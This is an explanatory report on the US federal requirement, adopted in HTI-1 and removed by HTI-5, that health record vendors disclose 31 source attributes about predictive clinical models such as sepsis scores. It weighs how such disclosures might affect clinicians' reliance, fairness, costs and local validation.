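# Do mandated disclosures about predictive models change how clinicians rely on them?

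## Predictions, reliance and the disclosure rule

Predictive models in hospitals are programs that learn from past patient records and produce a risk score or classification for a current patient. US hospitals run many of them inside the electronic health record to estimate, for instance, which inpatients are developing sepsis or which are likely to be readmitted within a month of discharge. Since the start of 2025, federal rules have required companies that sell certified record software to give users access to 31 facts, called "source attributes", about each predictive model they supply. These include the model's purpose, its training data, its test results and the developer's maintenance plans. In October 2026, the office that wrote the requirement published a rule that removes it at the end of December.

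The office adopted the requirement so that users could judge the quality of a model, and dropped it partly because it believed clinicians rarely looked at the disclosures. Both decisions rest on assumptions about how clinicians respond to a prediction and how information about the model could change that response.

### One sepsis score, from record to response

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's uncontrolled response to an infection. Its early signs, such as a fast pulse or a fever, are common in patients without sepsis, so staff can miss it or start treatment late. A sepsis model combines data already in the patient's record (age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results) into one number, which it recalculates as new values arrive.

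That number has no effect until the hospital sets a threshold, the score at or above which the software raises an alert. The hospital also decides who gets the alert and whether it interrupts their work. A nurse who sees a pop-up alert might go to the bedside and call a doctor, who orders blood cultures and antibiotics, or might close it and carry on. The best-known score of this kind is the Epic Sepsis Model, a proprietary product that comes with the Epic health record. Hundreds of US hospitals have used it, and outside researchers found that it performed worse than its developer had reported.

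Most arguments about such models depend on a few measures, which an invented hospital can illustrate. Suppose it has 1,000 inpatients, of whom 50 develop sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the model flags 40 of those 50 and 190 of the 950 patients without sepsis.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag: 760 of 950, also 80%.
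- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who have the condition: 40 of 230, or about 17%.

A model that is right about 80% of the sick and 80% of the well can still produce roughly five false alarms for every true one when the well greatly outnumber the sick. If the same model is used in an intensive care unit where 200 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, its positive predictive value rises to 50%. A figure from one hospital can therefore mislead another, so researchers distinguish external validation (testing on patients from outside the data the model was built on) from local validation (testing on patients of the hospital that will use it).

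Positive predictive value depends on the alert threshold as well as the model. If the first hospital raises the threshold until the model flags only 25 of the 50 patients with sepsis and 38 of the others, the positive predictive value rises to 40% and the alerts drop from 230 to 63, but the model misses 15 more patients with sepsis.

Developers often report the AUC instead, which is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUC covers all thresholds, it doesn't by itself show how many false alarms a hospital should expect at the threshold it uses. It also doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the condition occurs. In a well-calibrated model, about one in ten patients given a 10% risk have the condition.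 Halving all of that model's predicted risks would not change how it ranks patients, so the AUC would stay the same. But the risks would be too low, and a hospital with a fixed threshold would get fewer alerts and miss more patients.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is what a clinician says or feels about a model, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the clinician follows a prediction, ignores it or acts against it. Clinicians' reliance doesn't always match their trust. A doctor with a low opinion of a sepsis score may still order antibiotics when it triggers an alert, because treating seems safer than explaining later why nobody did. Another may rate the score highly on a questionnaire but close its alerts unread on a busy night. Higher trust after disclosure is therefore not enough to show that care has changed.

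The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones, so more reliance is not better in itself. In the invented hospital, ideal clinicians would act on 40 of the 230 alerts, dismiss the other 190, and find for themselves the ten septic patients the model missed. Dismissing an alert, or acting against its recommendation, is called an override. These clinicians would override 83% of alerts, while a ward that dismissed every alert unread would override 100%. These rates differ by 17 percentage points, and an observer who did not know which patients had sepsis could not tell whether a rate of, say, 90% was prudent or dangerous.

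The source attributes describe a model as a whole. A nurse who learns that about one alert in six is correct knows how much weight the average alert deserves, but still has to work out from the patient whether a particular alert is correct. This information could help clinicians who have a mistaken impression of the model, leading them to rely less on a weak one or more on a strong one. If it only made them warier of every alert, they would reject more true alarms along with more false ones. Disclosure could also affect care without changing how clinicians respond to alerts, if the hospital's own experts read the same facts and decided to move the alert threshold or not to install the model.

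### Model cards and the model facts label

The idea of a standard document for a predictive model is older than the federal requirement. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu, Zaldivar and colleagues (2019) proposed that developers publish a short structured document with each trained model. It would describe the model's intended use, training and evaluation data, performance measures and known caveats. It would also break results down by group, so that readers could see poor results for, say, older women even when the average was good. They meant it for a wide readership, including other developers, buyers and the people a model affects.

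Sendak, Gao, Brajer and Balu (2020) adapted the idea for clinicians in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels*. Their one-page "model facts" label, which they illustrated with a sepsis model, resembles the information that comes with a medicine. It contains a summary, the model's inputs and output, validation results, directions for use and warnings, including when not to use the model. It omits other details by design, since a clinician between patients will not read a technical report.

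Both proposals were voluntary for developers. US officials later used the term "model card" for the source attributes, but the federal version is a list of 31 fields with no page limit or set layout.

### What HTI-1 required

The requirement came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), in the US Department of Health and Human Services. ONC runs a certification programme for health record software. Developers take part voluntarily, but hospitals need certified software for Medicare's interoperability programmes, so most large vendors effectively have to take part. ONC added the attributes in its 2024 regulation *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, generally known as HTI-1.

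According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), a summary by a health technology association, certified software already had to provide a short list of information about decision support: a bibliographic citation, the developer, the funding source and the release or revision dates. Those items suit a reminder drawn from a clinical guideline but are of little use for judging a model whose behaviour comes from data.

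HTI-1 therefore divided decision support interventions (DSIs) into two categories. Evidence-based DSIs follow written rules, such as a prompt for a follow-up visit within 12 weeks because a national task force recommends it, and have 13 attributes. Predictive DSIs use relationships derived from training data to produce an output, and have 31. The predictive category is broad. *What New CDS Regulation Means for You* (2024), ONC's guide for clinicians, lists sepsis and readmission scores, forecasts of which patients will miss appointments, and language models that draft clinical notes. Developers decide whether a product falls within the definition; ONC published examples but did not rule on particular tools.

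The regulation, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), sorts the 31 attributes into nine groups. ONC's official certification guide, *Decision support interventions* (2024), reproduces them in full.

| Group | Fields | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer and contact details; funding source; the value the model outputs; whether that is a prediction, a classification, a recommendation or something else |
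| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users; whether the model should inform, augment or replace clinical management |
| Out-of-scope use | 2 | Tasks, situations and populations to avoid; known risks and limitations |
| Development | 4 | Who was included in and excluded from the training data; use of demographic, social and health status data as inputs; how representative the data are; their relevance to the intended setting |
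| Fairness | 2 | The developer's approach to fair output; methods for reducing bias |
| External validation | 4 | Source of the outside data; who ran the test; how representative the data are; the process |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness in test data from the training source; the same in outside data; references to studies of patient outcomes |
| Monitoring | 4 | Process and frequency of checks on validity and on fairness; results for each in local data |
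| Updates | 2 | Process and frequency of updates; how often the developer corrects performance after finding a risk |

For a sepsis score trained only on adults in general wards, the development fields would show who was in the data, and the developer would use the out-of-scope fields to caution against using the score on children. The performance fields would contain the test results. However, the regulation refers only to "validity" and "fairness" and does not list required statistics, so one vendor could report an AUC and another the sensitivity at a recommended threshold, making it hard for a hospital to compare the two products.

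For 11 of the 31 attributes, a developer could also comply without having any information, as long as the software indicated that it was not available. These were the four attributes on external validation, the two on performance in outside data, the one on outcome studies, the two on results in local data and the two on updates. The regulation makes no such allowance for the other 20. The only performance results a developer had to have were therefore from test data drawn from the same source as the training data, and these are the least likely to show how a model will perform in another hospital. HTI-1 required developers to disclose when a model had not been externally validated but did not require them to validate it, and ONC advised clinicians to treat a missing entry as a signal about the tool's quality.

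Besides providing the attributes, developers had to analyse each predictive model they supplied for risks to its validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. They had to take steps to reduce the risks they found and keep policies for how they acquire, manage and use data. They also had to publish a summary of these risk management practices and keep both the practices and the attributes under review after launch.

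From March 2024, a developer met the certification criterion by attesting to an authorised certification body that its product conformed. The body verified that the developer had attested but did not inspect the contents of the attributes, so they gave hospitals the vendor's own account of its product.

### Which models it covered, and who could look

Coverage depended on who supplied the model. HTI-1 applied in full to predictive models that a certified developer supplied as part of its certified product. That included another company's model if the developer offered it to customers as part of the product and so took on responsibility for it. For models that a hospital bought separately or that its own data scientists built, the record software had to provide the 31 fields and let the hospital edit them and add more, but nobody had to fill them in. This was true even if the model's score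 appeared on the same screen as the developer's. Two sepsis scores in one hospital could therefore look alike to a nurse but have very different documentation.

The software had to let "a limited set of identified users" read complete and up-to-date descriptions in plain language. ONC explained that the organisation using the software chooses these people, who might be administrators, selected front-line clinicians or both. A hospital could therefore meet every federal condition without giving any ward nurse access to the attributes. In its guide for clinicians, ONC said that the customer also decides where and when users see the attributes, and that clinicians should ask their leadership for access. The guide called reviewing the attributes good practice, but clinicians had no duty to do so.

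ONC also prescribed no display format, leaving developers to settle one with their customers. The HIMSS fact sheet describes three methods: showing the information directly, letting the user drill down to it, or linking out to it. Those words do not appear in the regulation text. Developers could meet the requirement by printing the information beside a score or by placing it two clicks away. The choice matters for any study of reliance because everyone who sees the score gets the information printed beside it, but only users who go looking find it two clicks away.

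HTI-1 required certified software to let users give feedback on alerts, and to make that feedback exportable with the action taken, the user, the date and the location. ONC's examples of actions included accepting, declining, ignoring and overriding. These records would have been especially useful for measuring reliance on predictive models, but the requirement covered only evidence-based interventions. A hospital could export a standard record of how its doctors responded to a guideline reminder, but federal rules did not guarantee the same for a sepsis score.

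Clinicians who did obtain access could discuss what they found, because certification rules bar developers from restricting public communication about the user-facing parts of their products. ONC told clinicians that they could praise or criticise a model's attributes in publications and among colleagues.

### Adoption and removal

ONC published HTI-1 in the Federal Register on 9 January 2024. The printed text gives an effective date of 8 February, but a later notice moved it to 11 March, the date on ONC's web page *HTI-1 Final Rule*. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to certify their products to the new criterion, and from 1 January 2025 the older decision support criterion no longer counted.

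ONC relaxed some related obligations during 2025 but did not suspend the attributes. According to its *Enforcement Discretion Notices* (2025), in June ONC stopped expecting developers to report the results of that year's "real world testing", a check on certified software in live use, for most criteria, including decision support. After a lapse in government funding that autumn, it also gave developers until 1 March 2026 to make technical updates due at the start of that year.

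By then ONC was preparing to withdraw the requirement. It published the proposed rule, HTI-5, on 29 December 2025 with 60 days for comment, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a summary by AHIMA, an association of health information professionals. ONC's web page on the proposal, also titled *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, describes a plan to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven more. One of the seven was the decision support criterion, which would remain without what ONC called the AI "model card" requirements. In the final version, ONC removed 14 criteria instead of 34 but kept the change to decision support. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an online commentary by Nonalgorithmic, reports that this change removes both the 31 attributes and the risk management duty.

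ONC's final rule officially takes effect on Monday 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review of the rule by the audit agency of the US Congress. ONC published the rule on 28 October, and its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text released for public inspection, sets the effective date at 60 days after publication, which falls on Sunday 27 December. Three of the rule's amending instructions take effect on 1 January 2027 instead. The decision support change is very probably not one of them, since ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* had scheduled it for the general effective date, and Nonalgorithmic also gives 28 December for the final version. Until the change takes effect, developers of certified software must still keep the attributes available and up to date.

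## The case for requiring disclosure

ONC intended the source attributes to correct a market failure. In HTI-1, it argued that developers know much more about the quality of their models than the hospitals that buy them do. A hospital that can't tell a good sepsis model from a poor one has little reason to pay extra for the good one, so a developer may never earn back what it spends on better data and outside testing. ONC feared that high-quality, high-cost developers would then leave the market, a pattern economists call adverse selection.

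ONC considered setting performance or design standards for models instead, but thought they would burden developers far more and suit a fast-changing field poorly. It also considered a voluntary database, but expected few entries because some developers had reason to keep their results private. As a compromise, it made disclosure compulsory but let developers mark some fields as missing. Since vendors sell many of these models nationwide, ONC wanted one set of expectations for the whole market.

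### How disclosure could improve care

The attributes could help clinicians decide whether a prediction suits the patient in front of them. For example, a sepsis alert might flag a woman in labour, whose fast pulse and high white cell count may be normal for her condition. If the attributes show that the developer left pregnant women out of the training data, her doctor has a specific reason to discount the score. A figure such as average sensitivity rarely bears so directly on one patient. ONC expected that clearly displaying what a model is and is not for could prevent some harmful treatment decisions. It did not estimate how many, because it knew of no attempt to measure the harm from misapplied models.

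Hospitals could also use the attributes to compare models before buying one or switching one on. ONC expected better-informed buyers to choose fairer, safer and more accurate products. It also expected more hospitals to adopt predictive models once they could be more confident in their quality. Choosing a better model could improve the alerts even if no ward nurse or doctor read the attributes.

### The ten-year benefit estimate

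ONC put a dollar value only on the gains from hospitals using better models, and only for two examples: sepsis and admissions for "ambulatory care sensitive" conditions, such as asthma, for which good outpatient care can often prevent a hospital stay.

For sepsis, ONC started from the annual cost of US admissions and multiplied it by three fractions.

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost of sepsis admissions | $24 billion | Published cost study |
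| Share of admissions that get a more sensitive model because of the rule | 2% in year three, rising by two points a year to 16% in year ten | Assumption |
| Gain in sensitivity from the better model | 5 percentage points | Assumption |
| Share of the cost saved when a model catches a case that it would otherwise have missed | 50% | ONC's reading of the literature, with no study cited for the figure |

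ONC expected no benefit in the first two years. In year three, 2% of admissions would account for $480 million in costs. Better models would catch an extra 5% of those cases, which account for $24 million, and early treatment would save half of that, or $12 million. The annual saving would reach $96 million by year ten, for a total of $432 million over the eight years.

ONC then applied the same fractions to the $33.7 billion annual cost of ambulatory care sensitive admissions, reasoning that models for predicting them also vary widely in accuracy. That added $606.6 million, for a total of about $1.04 billion before discounting. To allow for uncertainty, ONC recalculated the total with sensitivity gains of 2.5 and 10 points and with uptake growing by 1% and 3% a year, which gave results from $260 million to $3.1 billion. The $3 billion figure therefore depends on the most favourable value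 of both assumptions, and more than half of it comes from the non-sepsis admissions. Savings from sepsis alone would be at most $1.3 billion. ONC kept the 50% saving fixed throughout.

The strongest evidence behind the estimate is that sepsis models vary widely in performance. A systematic review that ONC cited found sensitivities from 64% to 98%, with a median of 81%, while outside researchers measured 33% for the Epic Sepsis Model. ONC also cited Burdick and colleagues (2020), who reported 39.5% fewer in-hospital deaths from sepsis with one model, along with shorter stays and fewer readmissions. Topiwala and colleagues (2019) had found much weaker performance from the same model, and ONC acknowledged that where and how hospitals deployed it might explain the difference. Because the gaps are so wide, a hospital could benefit greatly from choosing a model well.

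None of these studies tested whether disclosure leads hospitals to choose well. For evidence on this, ONC cited research in which people who read nutrition labels ate less fat. Those people may already have cared about their diet. ONC said that the findings were hard to transfer to predictive models, and its figure of 2% a year was a judgement.

A model that flags more septic patients saves money only if staff act on the extra alerts. ONC's calculation also has no separate term for this response, which it includes in the 50%, and it subtracts nothing for the extra false alarms that higher sensitivity can bring.

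Supporters can still cite the estimate, because the requirement did not need a large effect to cover its costs. ONC put developers' costs over the same ten years at between $85 million and $678 million, across 301 products. Under its central assumption about sensitivity, the benefits would cover even the highest cost if uptake grew by about 1.3% a year. ONC also left out many possible benefits, including fewer misapplied models, fairer models and less alert fatigue. However, its lowest benefit figure falls far short of the highest cost. Nobody commented on the analysis when ONC proposed it, and ONC has since rejected its own estimate.

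### Fairness

A model can perform well on average but poorly for one group. Suppose that 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis in the invented hospital are white and ten are Black, and that the model flags 36 of the white patients and four of the Black patients. Its sensitivity is 80% overall, but 90% for white patients and 40% for Black patients. ONC argued that biased models give some groups lower priority for treatment and steer others towards treatment they don't need. If buyers could see how fair models were, they could choose the fairer ones and reward their developers. ONC asked for ideas on how to quantify this benefit and received none.

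HTI-1 also required developers to disclose when a model used race, sex, pregnancy, disability status or social circumstances as inputs. ONC said in its guide for clinicians that this would help them spot tools that might discriminate. A separate federal rule bars hospitals from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patients, and a hospital that doesn't know a score uses race can hardly check whether that use is justified.

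However, a list of inputs can miss serious bias. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined an algorithm that selected patients for extra care, and ONC cited their study as an example of a deficient model. The algorithm did not use race, so a hospital that looked only at the inputs would have seen nothing wrong. But it predicted future health costs as a stand-in for medical need, and because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, it underestimated how much care Black patients needed. In such a case, it is more useful to disclose the value the model outputs, which would show that it predicts cost and not illness, and the fairness results by group. HTI-1 required both.

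### Hospitals with little bargaining power

A large hospital system can ask a vendor for validation results and choose another vendor if they are poor. It may also employ data scientists who can test a model on the system's own patients. A small rural hospital often can do neither and relies on whatever models come with its record software. HTI-1 entitled both to the same 31 fields for those models. Once the requirement ends, as Nonalgorithmic points out, this documentation will exist only where a hospital asks for it in its contract.

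The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members in internal medicine, warned in its comment on HTI-5 that vendors might turn once-compulsory features into paid extras. It said many small, independent and rural practices have no dedicated IT staff and depend heavily on vendors. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Public Comments on the Proposed Rule* (2026) contains the same warning, also a forecast, about certified functions in general.

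A small hospital may also have nobody who can interpret 31 fields of technical description, in which case a right to see them is of little use. To reduce that work, AMIA suggested a central or public repository where hospitals could compare products in a standard form. HTI-1 did not create one.

### The comments on removal

ONC's proposal to remove the requirement, along with much else in the certification programme, drew 305 comments. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of commenters opposed removing the attributes, and some said the attributes' real readers were hospital governance, procurement and safety teams. Nonalgorithmic doesn't name those commenters, but several organisations made similar arguments in their own letters.

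AMIA, which represents more than 6,000 informatics professionals, argued most directly that transparency mainly serves the committees that evaluate AI for a health system and, to a lesser extent, individual clinicians at the point of care. These committees request model cards from current and prospective vendors, and can use them to tell staff how to use a tool. If AMIA is right, counting how many doctors open the attributes misses much of their value. The LTPAC HIT Collaborative (2026), which speaks for technology users in long-term and post-acute care, also wanted model cards "for algorithm governance and safety".

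The Health IT End-Users Alliance (2026), a coalition of hospitals, physicians and health information professionals, said that the attributes help buyers make "smart purchase decisions" and that hospitals without them could waste money on unsuitable tools. TechTarget, a technology news publisher, reported that WEDI, a health data exchange group, also opposed changes to the decision support criterion.

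The American College of Physicians said that without the attributes, doctors would find it harder to tell what data a tool relies on and whether it fits their patients, and might face higher liability costs. AMIA reported that its physician members had repeatedly said they would not trust an AI tool unless they at least had the chance to see how its developer had trained it. They might not always look, but they would be more suspicious if they couldn't. On this view, the attributes help even when nobody opens them, because their availability may reassure doctors. That could also be a problem, since doctors might trust a model just because the documents exist, without learning whether it works.

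AMIA also cited an American Medical Association survey, published in February 2025, in which 78% of physicians said that information on how an AI tool's performance is monitored would be useful, and 72% said the same of validation data. These answers don't show how physicians would use the information during a shift.

Patients might use the attributes too. AMIA thought that model cards could help them ask informed questions about AI-generated recommendations and take part in treatment decisions. According to ONC's guide, patients who request their health records generally already have a right to see the source attributes of a model that a provider used in a decision about their care.

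Few of these organisations defended the 31 fields exactly as ONC had written them. The Health IT End-Users Alliance asked ONC to keep the requirement or replace it, and suggested surveying users and publishing which items they found useful, so that developers could concentrate on those. The American College of Physicians was open to a new framework with stricter oversight of riskier tools and clear accountability for developers. AMIA had complained about HTI-1's timetable and burden when ONC proposed it in 2023. It had wanted ONC to refine the rule gradually, and now objected to removing the whole framework.

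AMIA objected mainly to the timing. ONC had justified its proposal partly by saying it found no public evidence that the disclosures had improved care, for instance by exposing a deficient algorithm or prompting a hospital to test one locally. AMIA asked how ONC had searched for such evidence and what monitoring it had done. The attributes had been available to hospitals for barely a year, too short a time for most studies of patient care, and developers had already paid to build the software, so most of the remaining cost was upkeep. AMIA accepted that there was not yet enough evidence to judge how well the disclosures worked, and argued that ONC should keep them until there was.

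## The cases against the requirement

ONC removed the source attributes mainly because it thought they had too few users to be worth the cost. Legal scholars who distrust compulsory disclosure in general would add that a tidy document can make readers trust a poor product. Some clinical researchers argue that hospitals need to test a model repeatedly on their own patients, and that the developer's description can't replace that testing.

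### ONC's reasons for removal

In its December 2025 proposal, ONC cited developers who said that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to engage with the attributes during care. ONC said it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one, or that the attributes had improved care. It concluded that HTI-1 was based on a mistaken assumption that hospitals and clinicians would value this information when deciding whether to use a model.

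ONC's other reasons came partly from developers, who had complained that the requirement was a burden that held back innovation, and that it applied to companies with certified health record software but not to the many other firms selling similar tools. ONC accepted both complaints and said it lacked the legal authority to treat all these products alike. It also cited a January 2025 executive order that tells agencies to revise or rescind actions taken under President Biden's 2023 order on AI if they conflict with the aim of American dominance in the field.

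ONC took much of its argument against the requirement from a letter that the developers' trade association sent in April 2025, when it had been in force for less than four months. Developers know their customers, but they pay for compliance, so they have an interest in calling the requirement useless. Their software could in principle count how often users open the attributes, but ONC's proposal cites no such counts.

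### How much the missing evidence proves

A lack of evidence counts for more when evidence was likely to appear. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the attributes help. If helpful attributes had a 5% chance of producing a published result within a year, and useless ones had none, a year without results should lower that estimate to 49%. If helpful attributes had an 80% chance instead, the estimate should fall to 17%.

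There was probably little chance of finding a patient benefit, because hospitals had had the attributes for barely a year. ONC had forecast no benefit in the first two years in HTI-1, so finding none in the first year did not contradict its forecast. ONC nevertheless wrote that the benefits "are not being realized". It also described the forecast as up to $3 billion from sepsis, although more than half of that sum came from non-sepsis admissions.

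Vendors and hospitals hold access logs that could have provided evidence of use sooner, but no rule made them publish the counts. The annual real world testing of certified software might have produced some evidence. Elsewhere in the same proposal, ONC cited 2024 test results to show that clinicians routinely used a different function, which reconciles a patient's record with outside information. Epic's customers, for example, had reconciled 66 million medications. The 2025 results could have included similar counts for the attributes, but developers had no duty to collect them, and ONC stopped expecting decision support results that June.

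HTI-1 also let each hospital decide who could see the attributes, so the rule's design was partly responsible for their low use on the wards. ONC's claim about administrators is even weaker, because AMIA had reported that hospital committees ask vendors for model cards, and the record software doesn't track cards sent by email.

The California Department of Justice (2026) said ONC's claim contradicted its own inquiry into hospitals' decision tools, which began in August 2022. Many hospitals had told the department that vendors kept important information behind "proprietary walls". The department also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. These findings show that hospitals wanted information about models, but not that they used the attributes once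 they had them. The coalition has also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. That could support ONC's position, since some hospitals can evidently get disclosure without a federal mandate. But the systems the department named, including Kaiser Permanente, are large and have far more bargaining power than a rural hospital.

### Uneven coverage and executive orders

The developers were right that the rule covered only some products. Hospitals might therefore choose an undocumented sepsis score over the one from their record vendor because it was cheaper or available sooner, although ONC's proposal gives no example of this.

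Either extending the requirement or lifting it would remove the unfairness, but ONC couldn't extend it, so the choice is between a partial rule and none. The California Department of Justice preferred a partial rule because almost every acute care hospital outside the federal system uses certified records, as do roughly three in four office-based doctors. A rule that reaches most hospitals can still achieve much of its purpose, provided that the cost of complying doesn't push them towards products outside it.

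The executive orders have no bearing on whether the attributes work. The link to President Biden's order is also loose, since ONC noted that it had proposed the attributes more than six months before he signed the order. ONC argued that the attributes and the order shared the same aims. California replied that, under recent federal court rulings, an agency can't avoid justifying a change by pointing to a presidential instruction.

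### What the final rule kept

As Landi reported in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026), a news article on the final rule, ONC scaled back much of its original plan. It still removed the attributes, though it acknowledged that transparency has value. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three reasons: few clinicians looked at the model cards while treating patients, compliance work discouraged companies from investing, and responsibility for safe algorithms lies with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

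ONC therefore kept its arguments about use and burden. On this account, its claim about use had become more modest and easier to defend. It is plausible that clinicians rarely open a document during care, and this fits some commenters' view that governance and purchasing teams were the main readers. The opening pages of the rule also still cite two executive orders, one on deregulation and one on rules that restrict competition.

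ONC's proposal did not list oversight by other regulators among its reasons, and that oversight leaves a gap. Nonalgorithmic points out that many of the tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's device review. The nondiscrimination rule applies to hospitals and other providers and covers unfair treatment, not accuracy, so a sepsis model that missed two-thirds of septic patients in every racial group could satisfy it.

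### What the requirement costs

The government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers the entire rule (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The December proposal is a better guide to the share due to this change, because it shows how ONC calculated the savings for the decision support criterion. ONC multiplied its estimate of the hours of work per certified product by 232 products and an hourly cost of $139.

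| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-off work to build the decision support features | 2,200 hours | 4,600 hours |
| Yearly upkeep, assumed to be 12% of that | 264 hours | 552 hours |
| Upkeep saved, assumed to be 80% | 211 hours | 442 hours |
| Yearly updates to attributes and risk management information, all saved | 0 hours | 1,370 hours |
| Total saved per product each year | 211 hours | 1,812 hours |
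| Total saved across all products each year | $6.8 million | $58.4 million |

The midpoint of the range in the table is $32.6 million a year, about a fifth of the $167 million that ONC expected the whole proposal to save annually. ONC put the present value of the proposal's savings, continued indefinitely, at $1.53 billion. A fifth of that is about $300 million, and the table's range corresponds to roughly $60 million to $530 million. The share may differ in the final rule. ONC's total rose slightly even though the final rule removed 14 criteria instead of 34, so ONC must have changed its inputs or its method.

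The saving per product is between a tenth and nearly nine-tenths of a full-time employee's year. The range is wide because updating the information takes longer for developers that supply more tools. The high total assumes that all 232 products need the maximum updating, and the low total assumes that none needs any. Small companies with few models of their own would probably be near the low end. The figures also include the risk management duty and the 13 attributes for evidence-based tools, so the 31 predictive attributes account for only part of the saving.

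Developers can't recover the cost of building the features, which was between $71 million and $148 million at ONC's hours and hourly rate. AMIA was therefore right that removal saves only the upkeep, but at the midpoint, upkeep would exceed the cost of building them within about four years.

ONC's percentages for upkeep are judgements, as were its earlier assumptions about benefits. It said it knew of no published evidence on what share of the original cost developers spend each year maintaining a certified feature. It also expected developers to invest the savings in new technology instead of cutting prices, so hospitals would benefit only if the new products were better.

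The calculation leaves out any benefit that hospitals or patients lose. ONC counted only one cost, $284,132 for the time people would spend reading the rule. Under the central forecast in HTI-1, the benefits would have been about $29 million in the third year and $58 million in the fourth, while upkeep would have cost about $33 million a year at the midpoint. Removal therefore saves money overall only if that forecast was much too high. It may well have been, but the savings estimate doesn't test the forecast.

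### False reassurance

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that compulsory disclosure, which lawmakers use for mortgages, medical consent, privacy and much else, routinely fails. It works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, companies explain them clearly and accurately, and readers notice, understand and use them. Disclosures also accumulate, so each new one competes with the others for readers' attention.

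The source attributes are open to this criticism. A hospital with 20 covered models would have 620 fields to read, and developers would keep revising them. Vendors could report different statistics, so a reader who had learned to interpret one model's entries might have to start again with the next. However, most of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's examples concern consumers and patients who face an unfamiliar decision alone. A hospital committee that reviews models every month has more practice and can employ experts, so it might do better.

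Disclosure could also do harm if readers took the existence of a document as a sign of quality, or believed figures that didn't apply to their hospital. Suppose the developer of the invented hospital's sepsis model reports a sensitivity of 80%, measured on data from the same source as its training data. A doctor who believes this figure will expect about 1.3% of unflagged patients to have sepsis (10 of 770). If the model's sensitivity on this hospital's patients is really 40%, and its specificity is unchanged, about 3.8% of unflagged patients will have sepsis (30 of 790). A doctor who reads the document carefully and trusts it will then be far too reassured when there is no alert, and might stop looking for sepsis where a colleague who never opened it would have continued.

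ONC has described a similar misunderstanding of its certification programme. In the security section of the proposal, it said many people had assumed that certification involved rigorous tests of a product's defences, and some had expected attempts to break into the software. Developers only had to demonstrate basic features, such as controls on who could log in. The attributes could easily have given a similar impression that their contents had been tested, since certification bodies did not check what developers had written. California called certification "a marker of trustworthiness" in its letter defending the requirement, which is also a reason to worry about unverified contents.

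The California Department of Justice found that many hospitals already relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased. The attributes gave hospitals longer and more specific assurances from the same vendors. The department acknowledged that inadequate or misleading model cards would be of little use, and mentioned a 2024 settlement between Texas and a healthcare AI company over false claims about its products.

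Supporters can reply that clinicians who see no disclosure may still trust a score because it comes with the hospital's record software or because colleagues use it. In some cases the attributes could have reduced that trust, for example when the developer had to mark the external validation fields as unavailable. A specific claim also gives a hospital something to check and hold the vendor to. California saw poor model cards as a reason to improve the requirement, not to drop it. One improvement would be to require the same statistics from every vendor, and a prominent warning when nobody outside the company had tested the model.

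This objection is in some tension with ONC's. If almost nobody opens the attributes, few people can be misled by what they contain, and any reassurance would have to come from knowing that they exist. Experiments can test how much seeing information about a model changes clinicians' trust in it.

### Testing on local patients

The argument for testing models instead of describing them draws on the Epic Sepsis Model's weak results at the University of Michigan, where Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues (2021) tested it on their own hospital's patients in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) stressed the importance of external validation in an accompanying editorial, *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*.

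Youssef, Pencina, Thakur and colleagues (2023) argued in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that a good result at one hospital doesn't guarantee a good result at another, because patients, equipment and record-keeping differ between places and change over time. Developers also update their models, so a published test may concern a version that is no longer in use. They proposed that each hospital test a model before using it and at regular intervals while it is in use.

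A hospital testing a sepsis model might first run it for some months, recording scores without showing them to staff. It would then compare the scores with which patients developed sepsis and calculate sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration, both overall and for each patient group. It could use the results to choose an alert threshold or reject the model. It would repeat the test after an update, a change in laboratory methods or a set interval.

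Tests of this kind measure what a model does in use, while a developer's description can only predict it. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from a Medicare pilot in which software helps decide whether to authorise treatments in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the requests. Measuring this change required a record of both the software's answers and the reviewers' decisions.

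Youssef and colleagues' argument weakens the case for some of the source attributes, though the researchers were not attacking them. Six of the 31 attributes concern external validation or performance in outside data, which the researchers considered insufficient to show that a model is safe or useful. Another six concern monitoring and updates, which fit their proposal well.

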